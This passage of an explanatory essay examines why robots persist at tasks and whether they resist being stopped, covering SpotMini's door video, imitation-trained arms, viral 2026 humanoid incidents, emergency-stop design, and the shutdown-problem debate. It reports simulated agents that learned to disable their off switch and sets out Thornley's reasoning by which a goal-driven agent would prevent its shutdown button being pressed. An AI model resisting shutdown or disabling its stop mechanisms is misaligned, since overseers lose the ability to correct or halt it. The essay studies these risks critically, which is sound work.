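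*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) combines a task reward with a penalty for takeovers. The penalty also applies to several steps before each takeover, and is smaller for earlier steps because it is less certain that they caused the takeover. It stops after a set number of takeovers per episode, so that avoiding them doesn't become more important than the task. On a real UR5 arm, which learned to insert pegs and route cables, the method outperformed HIL-SERL on all five tasks after ten minutes of practice. The penalty made training considerably more efficient, which gives engineers a practical reason to keep using it.

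A falling rate of takeovers can't show what a robot has learned from being interrupted. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the share of time that an operator controlled the robot fell to nearly zero on five manipulation tasks. By far the most likely explanation is that the robot got better at the tasks, but a robot that had learned to hide its mistakes would produce the same decline.

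No robot experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a robot will learn to prevent a stop when it can. The experiment would not be difficult. Robot arms could practise a simple task with a stop button within reach and in view of their cameras, while a person pressed the button at random moments. One group would train with stops logged as endings and another with stops logged as time limits. If only the first group learned to cover the button or push it away, the way stops were logged would be the cause.

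Some engineers leave the decision about when to switch tasks to software outside the policy. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that may receive a new instruction while still carrying out an old one. Its designers labelled each skill as interruptible at once, interruptible at the next safe point, or not interruptible until finished. Walking can always be interrupted at once, but stopping halfway through handling an object could make the robot drop it. The robot switched at the correct moment in every episode, while the best of three comparison systems, which ignored these labels, did so in 51.6 percent of episodes on average. If a person gave this robot a new instruction during an uninterruptible skill, it would finish the skill first because its designers had programmed it to.

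## Persistence in robots that were not trained by reward

Some robots that follow rules like the G1's or copy demonstrations, without any training reward, also try again after a failure. At least one has strained against a person who was holding it back. If these robots persist much as reward-trained robots do, reward can't be the whole explanation.

### SpotMini and the man with the hockey stick

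In February 2018 Boston Dynamics, an American company that builds legged robots, released a video of a man with a hockey stick trying to stop SpotMini, a four-legged robot with an arm, from opening a door. The Independent's *Boston Dynamics robot fights back against armed man to open door* describes the robot flinging the door open and heading for the doorway. The man then grabs a piece of material at its rear and drags it backwards. SpotMini keeps its arm stretched out to hold the door while its legs scramble towards the opening. When he lets go, it steps back into position, turns the handle and walks through.

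*Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door* (Crowe, 2018) quotes the unusually frank description that Boston Dynamics published with the video. A person off camera drove the robot to the door, pointed its hand at the handle and gave a "GO" command, at the start and again at 42 seconds. After each command, the robot worked without help. A camera in its hand found the handle, and cameras on its body determined whether the door was open and guided it through. Software kept the robot walking and balanced, and the company wrote that this software also "adjusts behavior when progress gets off track".

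A person chose the door and the task, and at least one of the robot's new attempts in the video came after a new command. The company had built the software to cope with disturbances and was testing whether it did.

Many viewers saw the test as a fight. Trusted Reviews joked that Boston Dynamics was teaching its robots to fight back ahead of an uprising, though it also argued that a search-and-rescue robot must not give up after its first try. SlashGear's *Watch Boston Dynamics' Robot Shake Off An Aggressive Human* likened the robot's pauses at the door to those of an intelligent creature planning its next move. One reader of Crowe's article called the test "robot abuse" and thought it explained why robots would want to revolt. Boston Dynamics seems to have expected such reactions, because its description ends by noting that the testing does not irritate or harm the robot.

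### How much of SpotMini was engineered

According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, the company's legged robots have historically used model predictive control, the same method that controlled the simulated humanoid that gave way least when pulled. Spot, the commercial successor to SpotMini, used to score dozens of predicted step sequences in less than a millisecond and carry out the best one. Its walking software did not use reinforcement learning until version 4.0, years after the video.

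SpotMini's walking in 2018 was therefore almost certainly engineered. The company does not explain how the robot recognised a door handle. It may well have used a trained image network, but that would not explain why the robot went back to the handle.

Boston Dynamics hasn't published the door program from the video, but its later software for customers gives some idea of how such a program works. The company's *Arm Services* describes a door-opening service that proceeds in stages. The user tells Spot where to look for the handle and supplies some details of the door, and the robot grabs the handle, opens the door and walks through. If the robot is already holding the handle, a different command skips the grasping stage.

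A program with three rules would be enough to produce the retrying in the video:

- If the door is closed and the hand is empty, grasp the handle.
- If the door is closed and the hand is on the handle, turn it and pull.
- If the door is open, walk through.

If a man shoves the door shut, the cameras detect a closed door and the first rule applies again. Like the grasping arms in Kalashnikov and colleagues' study, the program needs no memory of the man or the failed attempt.

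Crowe was impressed that SpotMini braced itself and tugged harder on the door as the man pulled. Ordinary feedback can explain the straining. A spring-like controller, such as the ones in the arms and humanoids, would pull harder the further he dragged the robot, up to the limit of the motors.

The company's description mentions cameras for finding the handle, the door and the doorway, but nothing that detects people. It also mentions no stop command, so the video can't show how SpotMini would have responded to one. For customers trying door opening on Spot, Boston Dynamics' *Arm Door Command* provides an example program and a reminder to start a software emergency stop, which is separate from the routine that keeps the robot going.

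The video isn't good evidence of general autonomy either. Crowe quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said he would be impressed when someone from outside the company could choose a place, take the robots there and tell them to go through a door. Brooks suspected this was many years away.

Spot's newer walking policy was trained with a reward that includes terms for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. If someone repeated the hockey-stick test with a current Spot, that training would partly explain why it kept moving toward the door. A viewer could hardly tell the current robot from the earlier one by how each responded to being blocked.

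### Grasping at something that is no longer there

Robots that only copy demonstrations have no task reward. Their training depends on how closely their actions match the demonstrator's, not on whether they complete the task.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three vision-language-action models trained on demonstrations. Such models score above 90 percent on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Li, Zuo and colleagues also used. But LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects shifted too slightly to notice. Zhou and colleagues made larger changes. In one task, the model was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket.

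| Change | What a robot pursuing the goal would do | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet soup in place of the dressing | Look for the dressing, or stop | Grasped the soup |
| Dressing removed | Look for it, or stop | Closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood |
| Dressing moved | Reach for its new position | Reached for the old position |
| Instruction replaced with random letters | Nothing in particular | Picked up the dressing as before |

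Pursuing a goal means changing one's actions when they no longer lead to it. The arm would seem determined to someone who had just taken the bottle away, but its movement could no longer put the dressing in the basket, if that was the aim. The arms of Kalashnikov and colleagues did adjust their actions to a small extent, by following a ball that had rolled out of the gripper.

The demonstrations help explain the difference. If the bottle always stands in nearly the same place, "move to the bottle" and "move to this spot" predict the demonstrator's actions equally well, so training can't favour either one. They lead to different actions only when somebody moves the bottle.

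The results for moved objects are the firmest because they include success rates. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once an object was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual place, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. When objects were rearranged in one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time and the other two never did. The soup and the random letters are illustrated examples without counts. Zhou and colleagues also report that rewording an instruction could make a model fail, which is hard to reconcile with models ignoring their instructions. Perhaps the models differ in this respect.

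This is also not a fixed limit of such models. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists newer scores for six LIBERO-PRO settings, in which objects have swapped places or the instruction names a different target. π0 averages 0 percent and π0.5 averages 12.8 percent, but MolmoAct2, a more recent vision-language-action model, averages 33.5 percent.

A memorised motion can still be a problem for a person next to the robot. A model that closes its gripper on empty air might close it on a hand in the same place. If random letters leave the movement unchanged, the word "stop" might too. Zhou and colleagues tested neither case. A robot that kept moving after being told to stop would look disobedient, and the operator would need a way to stop the arm without going through the model.

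### Retrying because a program allows five attempts

Engineers have long given robots explicit instructions for what to do after a failure. In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) list the common ones: repeat the previous step, go back several steps, or carry out a hand-designed correction. They consider these instructions laborious to write and often not the best option. They instead trained a recovery policy with a reward only for success.

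*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a plain retry rule adds to policies that learned by imitation, each from between 3 and 100 demonstrations. When an attempt fails, the robot returns to its starting pose, leaves the objects where they are and tries again, up to five times in simulation. The plain rule leaves the policy unchanged between attempts, while the full FAR method also adjusts the policy after each failure.

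| Simulated tasks | One attempt | Plain retries | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks from ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| Three tasks from RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

The first two columns use the same policy and differ only in how many attempts the program allows. An engineer could remove this kind of persistence by changing the limit from five attempts to one. Retrying alone accounts for roughly 70 percent of FAR's improvement.

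The plain retries were not very effective, however. On a task that involved lifting a peg, a single attempt succeeded 53.3 percent of the time. If five attempts were independent of one another, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.533)⁵ ≈ 0.98

but the actual rate was 57.3 percent. Hao and colleagues explain that the policy tends to repeat its mistake, because demonstrations seldom include the situations that failures leave behind. Some starting arrangements may also have been too hard for it however often it tried. On a door-opening task retries helped far more, raising success from 46.7 to 80.7 percent.

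FAR makes the attempts less alike. A second network estimates how well the failed attempt was going at each moment and finds the movements followed by the largest drops. The software then adjusts the policy for a few seconds, making those movements less likely and better-rated alternatives more likely, and adds small random nudges to the next attempt. In one example, the gripper had pushed a can away on contact, and the adjusted policy picked it up on the second attempt. On a real arm, with up to three attempts at each of three tasks, FAR raised average success by 11.7 percentage points.

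The second network learned from reward signals, so the full method uses reward. The plain retry loop requires only information about whether an attempt has succeeded, which in these experiments came from outside the policy.

### Recovery as a separate skill

Repeating the same motion doesn't help if a ring is stuck at an angle on the tip of a peg. In Recova, Liu and colleagues therefore trained two policies for each task, one to do the task and one to correct problems, such as by pushing the stuck ring down or standing a fallen tile upright. An AI agent that writes code worked out many of the corrections in a simulated copy of the workstation. Both policies learn by copying successful examples, some from robots and some from people.

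While the task policy runs, a vision-language model checks the camera images every ten seconds. If something has gone wrong and the robot has a trained correction for it, the recovery policy has up to 50 seconds to apply it. If the model then finds the scene usable again, the task policy starts over. If the correction fails, or if the robot has stalled without disturbing anything, a person takes over. The operator can also take control at any time.

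On four real tasks with 20 trials each, the original task policies succeeded in 23.8 percent of trials. Further training on experience from the real robots raised the success rate to 77.5 percent, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5 percent. That last gain was eight more successes in 80 trials, one to three per task, so chance may account for part of it. In simulation, where the recoveries were written programs, Recova averaged 78.8 percent on the six LIBERO-PRO settings, against 71.7 percent for the best earlier system.

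Recova's designers limit the time and number of attempts a robot gets, and a robot that reaches these limits asks for help. It could still work against a person. The monitor checks the scene against images from the start of the attempt, so if someone deliberately took a ring off the peg, it might treat the change as a failure and have the robot undo it. Liu and colleagues don't report such a case. It would resemble Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that puts a chair back after a person has moved it, but it would happen without a reward that penalises change.

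### How far reward explains persistence

SpotMini and the imitation-trained arms support the skeptics' claim that persistence needs no general autonomy, and their behavior can be explained without assuming that they want anything. A few rules and a feedback controller could produce the struggle that newspapers described as fighting back, and an arm with a retry limit of five keeps trying after it fails.

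Robots that persist without having been trained by reward weaken the claim that reward design in particular is the cause. These robots have no reward to change, so to make one give up sooner, an engineer would have to change a rule, a controller setting, the demonstrations or the number of attempts. Skeptics could still argue that robots persist because of what their designers specified, demonstrated or let them practise, and that reward is one way of specifying it.

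The boundary between reward and imitation isn't sharp, either. Recova keeps the robot's successful runs for training and discards the failures, so the selection partly functions as a reward. For the task policy, it keeps only runs that completed the task without a human takeover, which favours avoiding takeovers as well as doing the task.

Reward matters more for resistance to control than for persistence. A fixed retry loop repeats its attempts for as long as the program allows, but it can't discover that covering an off switch prevents interruptions. A policy that only copies people could learn to cover the switch if the demonstrators did so. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, some agents found a button that disabled their off switch by trial and error, and kept pressing it because it raised their reward.

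## Public incidents in which a humanoid seemed to fight back

Boston Dynamics publicly described what SpotMini was doing in its video and who had commanded it. Much less information is available about the humanoids that alarmed people online in 2026, often just a short clip and a remark from whoever ran the robot. Nobody appears to have established publicly whether any of the four best-known robots was running a learned policy. The reward formulas in the earlier sections are therefore only possible explanations for what these videos show.

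### A dance in a restaurant

A humanoid was dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, when it came too close to a table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which one employee tries to pull the robot away and two more come to help. The robot keeps marching in place while they hold it, then freezes mid-dance when they deactivate it. The video spread in March, though Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*, dates the incident to a few weeks earlier.

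The person who posted the video wrote that three people couldn't hold the robot back. She later added that it hadn't seemed to hit the table on purpose.

An employee blamed human error, saying someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", according to The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*. Haidilao gave NBC News a different account, though the two could both be true. The company said the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", its moves were preprogrammed, and it was closer to the table than usual because a guest had asked for that, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026).

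A preprogrammed dance is typically a list of poses that the software steps through on a timer. The motors pull each joint towards the next pose, so the robot would keep marching even if someone held it. That is enough to explain the struggle. But "preprogrammed" describes the dance, not how the robot kept its balance. Some humanoids follow recorded dances with a learned policy, and training such a policy against pushes often makes it stiffer. If this robot had one, its training may have added to the force that the staff felt.

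The staff also had trouble switching it off. Ngo describes one of them holding the robot from behind while trying to open its control app, and all three ducking to avoid its arms. Joanna Stern, NBC's chief technology analyst, said that the robot had to have a kill switch but that the servers couldn't use it at the time.

### A robot on its back in Beijing

At the World Robot Conference in August, a humanoid fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to hold it down. They seemed unable to switch it off immediately. NDTV quotes a viewer who compared the robot to a toddler having a tantrum.

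The usual explanation is that the robot had lost contact with its remote control. NDTV and the social media post it reproduces both say only that this "reportedly" happened. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction, also citing unnamed reports. Neither outlet names the robot's maker.

*Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*, an article in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, goes further and claims that the lost signal paralysed the robot's balance system. That would be an unusual design, because humanoids normally balance using onboard computers, and the remote only sends commands such as "walk" or "turn". Losing the signal shouldn't by itself make such a robot fall, although one electrical fault could cause both the signal loss and the fall.

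The thrashing has several possible causes. A fall-recovery policy may have been running without getting the robot upright. A walking controller may have kept producing steps with no ground under the robot's feet. Or a damaged sensor may have reported the wrong joint angle, so that a motor kept correcting an error that didn't exist. The video isn't enough to tell which of these happened, but a record of the joint commands and sensor readings probably would be.

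Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* describes another robot at the same conference that picked up too much speed in a running trial, failed to stop or turn, and crashed into a barrier. It was at least as far out of control as the robot on the floor, but the crash looked like an accident rather than a fight because nobody was holding it.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

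A standing humanoid falls over if it loses power, whereas an arm bolted to a factory floor can usually lose power safely because brakes hold its joints. Engineers therefore give humanoids gentler ways to stop, but each has a weakness.

A software stop ends the current routine or sets the commanded speed to zero, while the controller keeps the robot upright. This works only if the controller is working properly and accepts the command. It may also have little effect on a robot that is on its back while the controller is moving its limbs to stand it up.

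In a damping mode, the motors stop pulling towards a target and only oppose movement. In the formula for joint torque in the section on pulls, this means setting Kp to zero:

τ = −Kd·q̇

The joints then move as if through thick oil, and the robot sinks. If its weight puts a torque of 20 newton-metres on a knee and Kd is 10, the knee folds at about 2 radians per second, and the robot takes about a second to go down. If its legs gave no support, its hips would drop half a metre in about a third of a second. A person can also move a damped robot's limbs slowly, because the motors don't drive them back.

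Cutting the power removes all motor torque. This is the most dependable stop because it doesn't rely on the control software, but a standing robot may fall on someone. The robot in Beijing was already on the floor, so cutting its power would have carried little of that risk. It is not known why the engineers held it down instead. Perhaps the switch was on the robot's back and the robot was lying on it.

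Engineers decide beforehand what a robot does when it loses its radio link. A common safeguard is a timer. The remote sends a signal several times a second, and if none arrives for, say, half a second, the robot starts to stop by itself. Without the timer, the robot may keep following its last command. At one metre per second, it would walk ten metres in the ten seconds that an operator might need to notice the problem and catch up with it. Báo Lâm Đồng says that robots should normally lock their joints or cut the power when they lose the signal. Either would make a standing humanoid fall, so it may be safer for the robot to stop walking, keep its balance for a moment and then lower itself.

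### A switch that the policy can't detect or affect

If someone cuts power to the motors, a policy may keep computing target joint angles, but these no longer move anything. Damping mode works similarly as long as the policy can't change the motor gains or switch out of that mode.

To oppose such a stop, a policy would need an input that indicated the stop was coming and an action that made it less likely. A policy that receives only joint readings and a velocity command has no input from the switch and no equivalent of the button in Langlois and Everitt's off-switch task.

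However, even if a robot's software has no connection to the stop switch, a swinging arm can keep people away from a button on the robot's back. This makes the robot more dangerous, but it doesn't mean the policy has learned to block access to the button. Nobody has reported that any of these robots had a chance to learn that in training.

### The kick that hit the remote control

The incident that looked most like resistance to control happened on 7 September in Shaoxing, eastern China. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) reports that a few seconds after the operator started the robot's program, the robot moved quickly towards him and kicked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged another movement, picked up the remote and walked away. The robot then leaned forward in what looked like a martial-arts bow. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, citing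 Reuters, adds that the man was not hurt.

*Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that the developers blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a miscalibrated motion sensor. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the robot and that it was supposed to mimic human movements. That could mean playing back recorded movements or copying a person live, and the kick would need a different explanation in each case.

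The bow suggests that the robot was performing a fixed martial-arts routine and carried on to the end after hitting the remote. The developers' explanation is compatible with this. If a faulty sensor put the robot's heading off by 20 degrees, it would be about 70 centimetres to one side after advancing two metres, which could bring a man standing beside its path within reach.

A similar accident had happened a few weeks earlier at a botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-western China. ТСН's *В Росії робот влаштував бійку з покупцем* reports that a humanoid performing martial arts hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick, wobbled, regained its balance and continued its performance. The boy had no remote control, and in both cases the robot may have hit whatever was in the path of its leg.

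The researchers in Shaoxing could test whether the remote affected the kick by running the same program with the remote on a stand somewhere else. If the robot kicked at the same point in the routine and in the same direction, the remote was irrelevant. If it kicked toward the remote wherever the stand was placed, the incident would need a very different explanation.

### A push, a touch on the back and several kicks

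In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a man held out his hand to a humanoid called Syoma and pushed it when it did not respond. *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, reports that the robot made a small hop and then tried to kick the man, who got out of the way. But TSN, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that it hit him with its arms and legs.

The hop could be ordinary balance recovery, since a pushed robot has to move its feet to stay up. The kicks are harder to explain that way. Standing on one leg makes balancing more difficult, and staying upright doesn't require aiming the other leg at a customer, so something else probably started a fighting routine.

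Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* points to a possible trigger for the robot's reaction. After the push, an employee in a black shirt appears to touch the robot's back, and the robot takes up a fighting stance only after that. The employee may have pressed a button. According to Charter97's *В России робот вступил в драку с покупателем магазина* (2026), the scene ended when an employee went behind the robot and pressed the power button on its back.

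The shop joked on Instagram that Syoma was undergoing a "restart of emotions" and that the customer had got away with a slight fright and perhaps a new iPhone. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*, which quotes the post, notes that the shop often uses the robot in comic advertising, including a series in which Syoma goes on a date. It leaves open whether the cause was a fault, a badly programmed reaction, remote control or a staged scene. The joke, the advertising and the touch on the back make staging quite plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

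Despite these doubts, the OECD lists the event in a public database of AI incidents as *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026). The entry's summary, labelled as AI-generated, describes an unexpected attack and mentions the risks of "autonomous AI systems". Incident counts based on such entries could therefore include advertisements mistaken for attacks.

### Hard to stop, faulty or resisting

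News reports tend to confuse three problems. A robot is hard to stop if the people around it have no quick, safe way to stop it moving. It malfunctions if it departs from what its designers intended. It resists control if it acts to prevent or undo a stop because it is a stop. Either of the first two problems can occur without the other.

| Incident | Hard to stop? | Malfunction? | Evidence of resistance |
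|---|---|---|---|
| Cupertino | Yes, staff struggled with the controls | No, according to Haidilao | None. It was already dancing before staff took hold of it |
| Beijing | Yes, engineers held it down | Probably, cause unknown | None. It was already thrashing when they stepped in |
| Shaoxing | Unclear, the routine seems to have ended by itself | Yes, according to the developers | It hit the remote, but nothing shows that it detected the remote |
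| Saratov | Briefly, until someone pressed the power button | Unknown, possibly staged | None. The kicks followed a push, not an attempt to stop it |

Even if Syoma's kicks were a real reaction to the push, they would be retaliation. That is alarming, but it differs from resisting a stop, and nobody describes Syoma as protecting its power button.

A humanoid grabbed a student at a performance in Xi'an. In eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, Gao Huan, a researcher at Chongqing Normal University, rejects talk of "independent awareness" and suggests a fault in motion control or too few safeguards on site. The company blamed possible radio interference from drones, but Gao thought it more important to ask why the robot could still reach a person after it had begun to behave abnormally.

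His question also applies to Cupertino, where the robot may have had no fault. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue* treats that incident as a design problem, because the robot apparently could not reliably detect that it was too close to a table and stop. A better reward would not necessarily have helped. The restaurant needed more space around the robot and a stop button that every server knew how to use.

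### Safety standards and a robot that kneels

Safety standards for machinery generally require an emergency stop to cut the power, either at once or after a controlled halt. That suits machines that stay put when the power goes off. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO standards usually take about three years, so this one is probably still a draft. Its industrial scope seems to exclude robots that dance in restaurants or greet customers in shops.

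In September 2026, Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoids work in commercial operations for Amazon and Toyota, unveiled Digit 5, a robot that deals with the falling problem by lowering itself first. The company says that Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the design and, in its title, attributes fear to the robot. Engineers built in the kneeling as a safety function, and it is no more evidence of fear than the Saratov kicks are evidence of anger.

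Cutting power to a kneeling robot is less dangerous than cutting power to a standing one, because it has less far to fall. Digit 5 also starts to respond before anyone touches it or looks for a switch, which would have helped in Cupertino. But this protects people only if the robot detects them in time, and it can repeatedly lift about 23 kilograms. A promotional video can't show how reliably it notices someone half hidden behind a shelf, or how it gets down safely with a full load in its arms.

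## The skeptics' argument and the replies to it

Skeptics explain trained persistence much as Digit 5's engineers would explain its kneeling, with a reward in place of a built-in rule. Step by step, their argument runs:

1. The persistent behaviour raises the robot's return under the reward that trained it.
2. When engineers change that reward, the behaviour weakens or disappears.
3. The robot keeps at its task but does nothing to protect its ability to act, such as guarding its off switch.
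4. So the behaviour is evidence neither of general autonomy, meaning the pursuit of goals across many kinds of situation, nor of resistance to control.

The published reward formulas mostly support the claim about return, since freeing a foot, grasping again or pushing a chair aside usually earned the robots more than giving up would have. The evidence that changing the reward changes behaviour is good, but there is less of it. Xia and colleagues got robots to steer around cups by raising a single penalty. But two of Li and colleagues' humanoids differed in stiffness despite having identical rewards, and SpotMini strained towards its door even though its software was almost certainly never trained on a walking reward.

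The claim that robots don't protect their ability to act has the least evidence, because hardly any robot in these studies could have protected it. When Langlois and Everitt gave simulated agents on a grid a way to disable their off switch, two of four algorithms learned to do so.

### Who argues along these lines

Several writers hold views close to this one, but they write mainly about AI in general or language models, not the controllers that move a robot's joints. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period "notorious" for producing behaviour that nobody intended. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect agents designed this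 way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

They also imagine a robot sent to a shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal. They argue that people would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with something important. This argument assumes that people can shut the robot down, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that people discover problems in low-stakes settings, but the dancing robot in Cupertino was already working among customers when the staff found that they couldn't switch it off quickly.

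Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, are closer to the skeptics' reasoning about evidence. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they criticise research on whether language models "scheme", that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim once produced a "sentence" of 16 signs, made up almost entirely of repeated requests for an orange. Herb Terrace, who led that project, came to suspect that the apes had simply learned that signing a lot brings food sooner. Nim kept signing until he got the orange, much as a grasping robot arm keeps reaching until it holds something.

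Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to rule out such mundane explanations first. They point out that many of the alarming experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. They suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, and nobody would worry if it wavered between the two.

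They also warn about anecdotes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience that the language model GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, went to Taskrabbit to hire a person. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher suggested Taskrabbit and did the browsing, because the model had no access to the web. The SpotMini video was similarly less dramatic once viewers knew that a person had given the "GO" commands.

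However, Summerfield and colleagues consider the methods too weak to support strong claims either way, and they don't conclude that scheming is absent or even unlikely. A skeptic who infers that a robot has no drive because its behaviour is no evidence of one claims more than they do.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes the bolder argument that a properly designed AI system has conditional goals that people control from outside, so it need not develop any ambition to survive. This is a fair description of ANYmal's walking controller, which earns reward for speed only while an operator commands it to walk. It fits HoST less well, because that getting-up policy receives no commands.

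### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid being stopped

The opposing case is that staying switched on helps with many goals, so a machine could have reason to resist shutdown without fearing death. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, cites Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) for this argument, known as instrumental convergence. He also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell (2019): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

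Russell's example is awkward for the skeptics because fetching coffee is a very narrow goal. Even with no wish to live and no other goal, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off if it can foresee that this would leave the coffee unfetched and can do something about it. A narrow goal alone therefore doesn't protect people, who are protected from most of the robots in the earlier sections because those robots can't foresee or influence a shutdown.

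Thornley makes the same distinction. He contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind, with an imaginary agent called Robot. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so its goals, if it has any, don't matter. Robot knows about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it shuts down depends partly on its goals. A walking policy is like MuZero. But an agent can move from MuZero's category to Robot's without explicit knowledge, as some agents in the off-switch task did by trial and error.

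Thornley then works out what an agent like Robot would do. It has three options. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability g. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. Suppose the agent values staying on at U and being shut down at P. An action that leads to a press with probability p is then worth

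pP + (1 − p)U

Suppose U is 10, P is 4, and f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Preventing the press is then worth 9.4 to the agent, leaving the button alone 7, and causing the press 4.6, so the agent prevents the press. If P were larger than U, it would do best by getting itself shut down. Thornley proves that agents will interfere with the button without assuming that they assign such numbers. His proof has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't mind, apart from the consequences, whether it has tampered with the button.

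Thornley shows why it is difficult to build an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, using the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. The agent may run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If its preferences are also consistent and cover every pair, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the remaining pairs, at least 30, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

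His last theorem is that a more patient agent, meaning one that values later results more, will sacrifice more now to influence a later shutdown. If an agent earns 1 point per step indefinitely, everything after the current step is worth 9 points with a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 points with a factor of 0.99. An agent that could prevent an imminent shutdown by giving up points now should give up as many as that. Kalashnikov and colleagues' grasping arms used the lower factor and Li and colleagues' humanoid the higher one. The humanoid had no way to make such a trade, so the difference doesn't mean it was more inclined to resist shutdown. But when engineers raise the discount factor to make a robot plan further ahead, they also raise the number of points it should give up to avoid shutdown if it ever can.

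### Dropping it when asked

Thorstad replies that Thornley's result describes agents that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something revolting on a walk and drops it when told to. Left to himself, the dog would rather eat it, but once he has been told to drop it, he would rather drop it. A request to shut down suggests to the agent that carrying on may lead to something bad. It also gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason to comply, even if it would otherwise prefer to continue.

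Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts that engineers could be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough, because they understand so little about what goes on inside such systems. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore people and cause a catastrophe, and that Thornley hasn't shown that it would be.

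Thorstad is arguing about human extinction, a far more severe harm than those a restaurant needs to worry about. He says his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't eat him. A 35-kilogram humanoid that fails to drop things one time in ten when asked could still break someone's wrist, even though it would pose no threat to civilisation.

Engineers can write the dog's conditional preference directly into the reward for the robots in this dispute, as ANYmal's designers did with its stop command. The robot does not need to respect human wishes, as long as its policy receives the command.

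A more radical proposal is to train agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simulated agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to change when the game ends. The agents receive reward for choosing short and long games equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in each, and they learned to do both almost perfectly.

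Thorstad objects that making agents indifferent to how long the game lasts makes them worse at their job. In one layout, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while the indifferent agent takes the short game half the time and misses one coin when it does. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the longer game.

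Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who points out that nobody panics when a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger on a low battery, because designers built that in. The vacuum cleaner acts to keep itself running, so self-maintenance alone can't be a sign of resistance to control. If a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a vacuum cleaner trained to be indifferent to how long it runs might return to its charger only half the time.

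### A robot without a motive can still injure someone

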